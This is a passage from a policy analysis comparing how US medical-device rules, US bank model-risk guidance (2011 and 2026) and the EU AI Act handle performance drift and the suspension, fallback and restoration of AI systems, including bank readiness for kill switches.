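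Withdrawal depends on general device law. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the FDA can order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. But gradual drift may not look like a malfunction. A radiologist who finds one pneumonia that the AI missed can't tell from that case that the AI's detection rate has fallen by ten percentage points. A hospital can stop using the device at any time, but a change control plan binds the manufacturer and doesn't require the hospital to monitor the device or keep a fallback.

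A plan can allow for some changes in the environment, such as a new type of scanner. But the modified device has to keep its intended use, so a plan for a device that detects pneumonia probably wouldn't let the manufacturer add detection of a newly discovered disease.

In September 2025 the FDA also requested comments on practical ways to measure how well devices perform once hospitals are using them, including how to identify and manage "performance drift" (Newberger 2025, *Request for Comments*). The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the agency listed changes in clinical practice among the causes, so it recognises that a device's performance can decline even when the device itself stays the same. The FDA also asked about monitoring triggers and response protocols, according to In Compliance's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The request created no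 new duties, and it suggests that the FDA had not yet settled what should trigger a response.

### What US bank guidance lost in 2026

Banks use models to approve loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, usually called SR 11-7, on managing these models. Under the guidance (OCC, 2011), a bank that found significant deficiencies in a model during validation should not use it, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the bank had fixed them. Risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use, and banks should have contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable.

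The 2011 guidance also had a sensible test for restoring a model. It said banks should validate a redeveloped model before using it, and compare the forecasts of the original and adjusted versions with the same outcomes. If the adjusted version did no better, it probably needed more work. This comparison would have helped the hospitals with the pneumonia detector.

Banks were also supposed to track overrides and how well they turned out. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, often meant that the model needed revision. The guidance warned that user complaints are a less balanced signal, because people seldom challenge a result that benefits them. For example, loan officers who earn commission are unlikely to report that a model has started approving too many loans.

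In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text with the much shorter guidance in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Some of the changes are small but important. For example, if outcomes stay outside a bank's limits, adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model now "may be warranted", whereas the 2011 wording was "is warranted".

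| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of review | At least yearly | Depends on the model |
| Who may restrict a model | Risk-control staff | Not specified, though reviewers should have enough influence to bring about changes |
| Overrides | Track and analyse them | Not mentioned |
| Loss of a vendor's model | Have a contingency plan | Not mentioned |
| Redeveloped model | Validate before use | No separate rule, but banks generally validate models before first use |

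Suppose a bank's model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default within a year, and the bank tolerates up to 4%. A large local employer then closes, and 6% default. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank should change the model, and its risk staff should be able to restrict the model's use in the meantime. Under the 2026 guidance, the bank would generally consider whether to change the model. Examiners won't criticise the bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of the model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

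The agencies argue for the revision on the grounds that practices should fit each bank's risks, and they expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The argument has some merit, since a yearly review of a model that hardly affects anything wastes staff time. But dropping the recommendation to name the person who can restrict a failing model is harder to defend, because this would be very easy for a bank to do. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

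Both versions cover changes in the problem, since a bank should monitor whether new products, clients or market conditions have made a model less suitable. Neither directly addresses a change in the bank's own goals, although a new business strategy would often bring new products or clients.

### AI agents in banks

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A calculation like Robodebt's income averaging would probably be excluded too, regardless of the harm it caused.

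A commentator in American Banker complained that this left bankers to work out the risks of agents for themselves. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies. The industry's reaction seems milder. The OCC's notice to banks about the revision, *Model Risk Management* (2026), promised a request for information on their use of AI, and the American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal (2026) carried a statement welcoming the plan.

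In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). (The document calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order.) The framework bases risk on what a system can do rather than how advanced it is. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

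This framework is closer to what the distributor needs than the model guidance is. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may write down in advance which circumstances might require it to suspend an agent. For more consequential uses, it may also test how it would suspend the agent, keep operating and recover.

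The framework creates no enforceable requirements, but it could still influence banks. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that examiners were already asking about kill switches during routine examinations. If supervisors ask about them every year, banks will probably want to have a good answer.

### The EU's duty to suspend

The European Union's AI Act has the clearest rule on withdrawal. It distinguishes providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the deployer's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or judging whether a person can repay a loan. A deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental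 rights, it must suspend use and tell the authorities and the provider or distributor.

The deployer has to suspend the system if it has reason to think there may be a risk, even without proof. But the Act protects people from harm rather than firms from losses. The bank might not have to suspend a model that doubles its default rate by approving too many loans, but it probably would have to suspend one that starts wrongly rejecting applicants from one ethnic group, even if its profits rose.

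Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them safely. Under Article 26, deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify whether these people must be able to make the decisions without the system or only supervise it. The Finnish accountants could presumably have learned to stop their software safely, but they had to relearn the calculations when they lost it.

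Article 26 also doesn't require a fallback or define when a deployer may resume using the system. If the provider substantially modifies the system, it generally needs a new assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Systems that keep learning after release don't need a new assessment for changes the provider specified in the original one. This exception resembles the FDA's change control plans.

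The duty to suspend also seems to apply to the whole system. In the reordering example, the distributor did much better by taking back only building contractors' orders. A deployer could try to argue that a system is safe for some cases and keep using it for those, but Article 26 does not explicitly provide for partial withdrawal.

Providers have a separate duty under Article 72 to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. That could reveal drift that no single deployer has enough cases to notice. Deployers who control the input data must also ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, which should help with covariate shift. However, the provider defines the intended purpose, so a deployer could meet all these duties and still use a system whose goal no longer suits the deployer.

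Most of these requirements don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed deployers' duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*. The European Commission had argued that companies needed the technical standards before they could comply.

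Article 72 may be a partial exception. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists it as having applied since August 2, 2026 to providers of AI in some regulated products. If that is right, those providers must already monitor whether their systems comply with requirements that mostly don't apply yet.

Banks that follow EU financial rules on internal governance automatically meet Article 26's monitoring duty. This exemption refers only to monitoring, so a bank probably still has to suspend a dangerous system.

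### Stopping a system with nothing to replace it

| | US medical devices | US bank models, 2026 | EU high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers withdrawal? | Nothing in the change control rules; likely serious harm can lead to a recall | Nothing specific; banks set their own limits | Reason to think that use may endanger health, safety or rights |
| Who can stop the system? | Manufacturer, hospital or FDA | The bank | Deployer, provider or authorities |
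| Must a fallback exist? | No | No | No, but people must be able to stop the system safely |
| What does restoration need? | Passing the plan's tests, or a new authorisation | Whatever validation the bank thinks suitable | No test for deployers; a new assessment after major changes |
| Does it cover a change in the problem? | Only changes the plan foresaw | Yes, including new markets and clients | Partly, through inputs and lifetime monitoring |

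None of the three sets an error rate at which an organisation must stop using a system. That is reasonable, because the right threshold depends on how well people would do the same work and what they would cost. The distributor's AI made slightly more mistakes than its human buyers after a shock that made both less accurate, but it was still worth keeping because it cost less to run.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer has to consider whether an AI system presents a risk, but not whether the fallback would be riskier. Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls starts to miss 3% of urgent ones, and tired staff working without it would miss 5%. A literal reading of Article 26 could require the service to suspend the system even though it is safer than the staff alone. Authorities might interpret the rule more flexibly, but a service shouldn't have to rely on that during an emergency.

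In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, an interviewee named Meghji argues that taking an AI offline in the middle of payments or fraud screening, with no fallback, is "its own operational incident". Meghji recommends slowing the system down first, then restricting it, then adding human approval, and stopping it completely only after that. This fits the evidence on partial withdrawal. But if an agent is doing serious damage by the minute, an organisation may need to skip the early steps.

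### Can organisations follow these rules?

There is little evidence on whether the rules change what organisations do. The American Banker headline refers to a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, but it overstates the result. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of 230 banking professionals named kill-switch protocols or failure reporting as the area where they were least prepared. This is reasonable evidence that many bankers are worried about withdrawal, but it doesn't show how many banks could manage it, because a bank can have a kill switch and still be less prepared there than elsewhere, and several respondents could work for the same bank. CIMCON also sells risk-management software, so it has an interest in making banks sound unready.

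Meghji's more serious criticism is that most institutions haven't defined abnormal behaviour, so they wouldn't know when to use the switch. Work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests the problem goes beyond banks. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, already advised organisations to assign responsibility for deactivating systems whose performance no longer fits their intended use, but it didn't supply a trigger or a test for drift.

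In 2025, NIST held three workshops with practitioners and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI after deployment. The resulting report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, proposes categories of monitoring and lists gaps and open questions, but imposes no duties. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, which suggests that many organisations want to monitor their systems but aren't sure how. A summary by the consultancy iason lists drift detection, reliable outcome data and feedback between people and AI among the difficulties. These are largely the problems that research on drift detection has yet to solve.

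A legal duty to monitor can't make delayed outcomes arrive sooner or show whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. It might give firms a reason to pay for random audits, but only if regulators specifically ask for them. The EU could do so in the template it is preparing for providers' monitoring plans. The amended AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Commission until September 2, 2027 to publish the template. Publishing it that late would leave some providers only three months before the main requirements apply.
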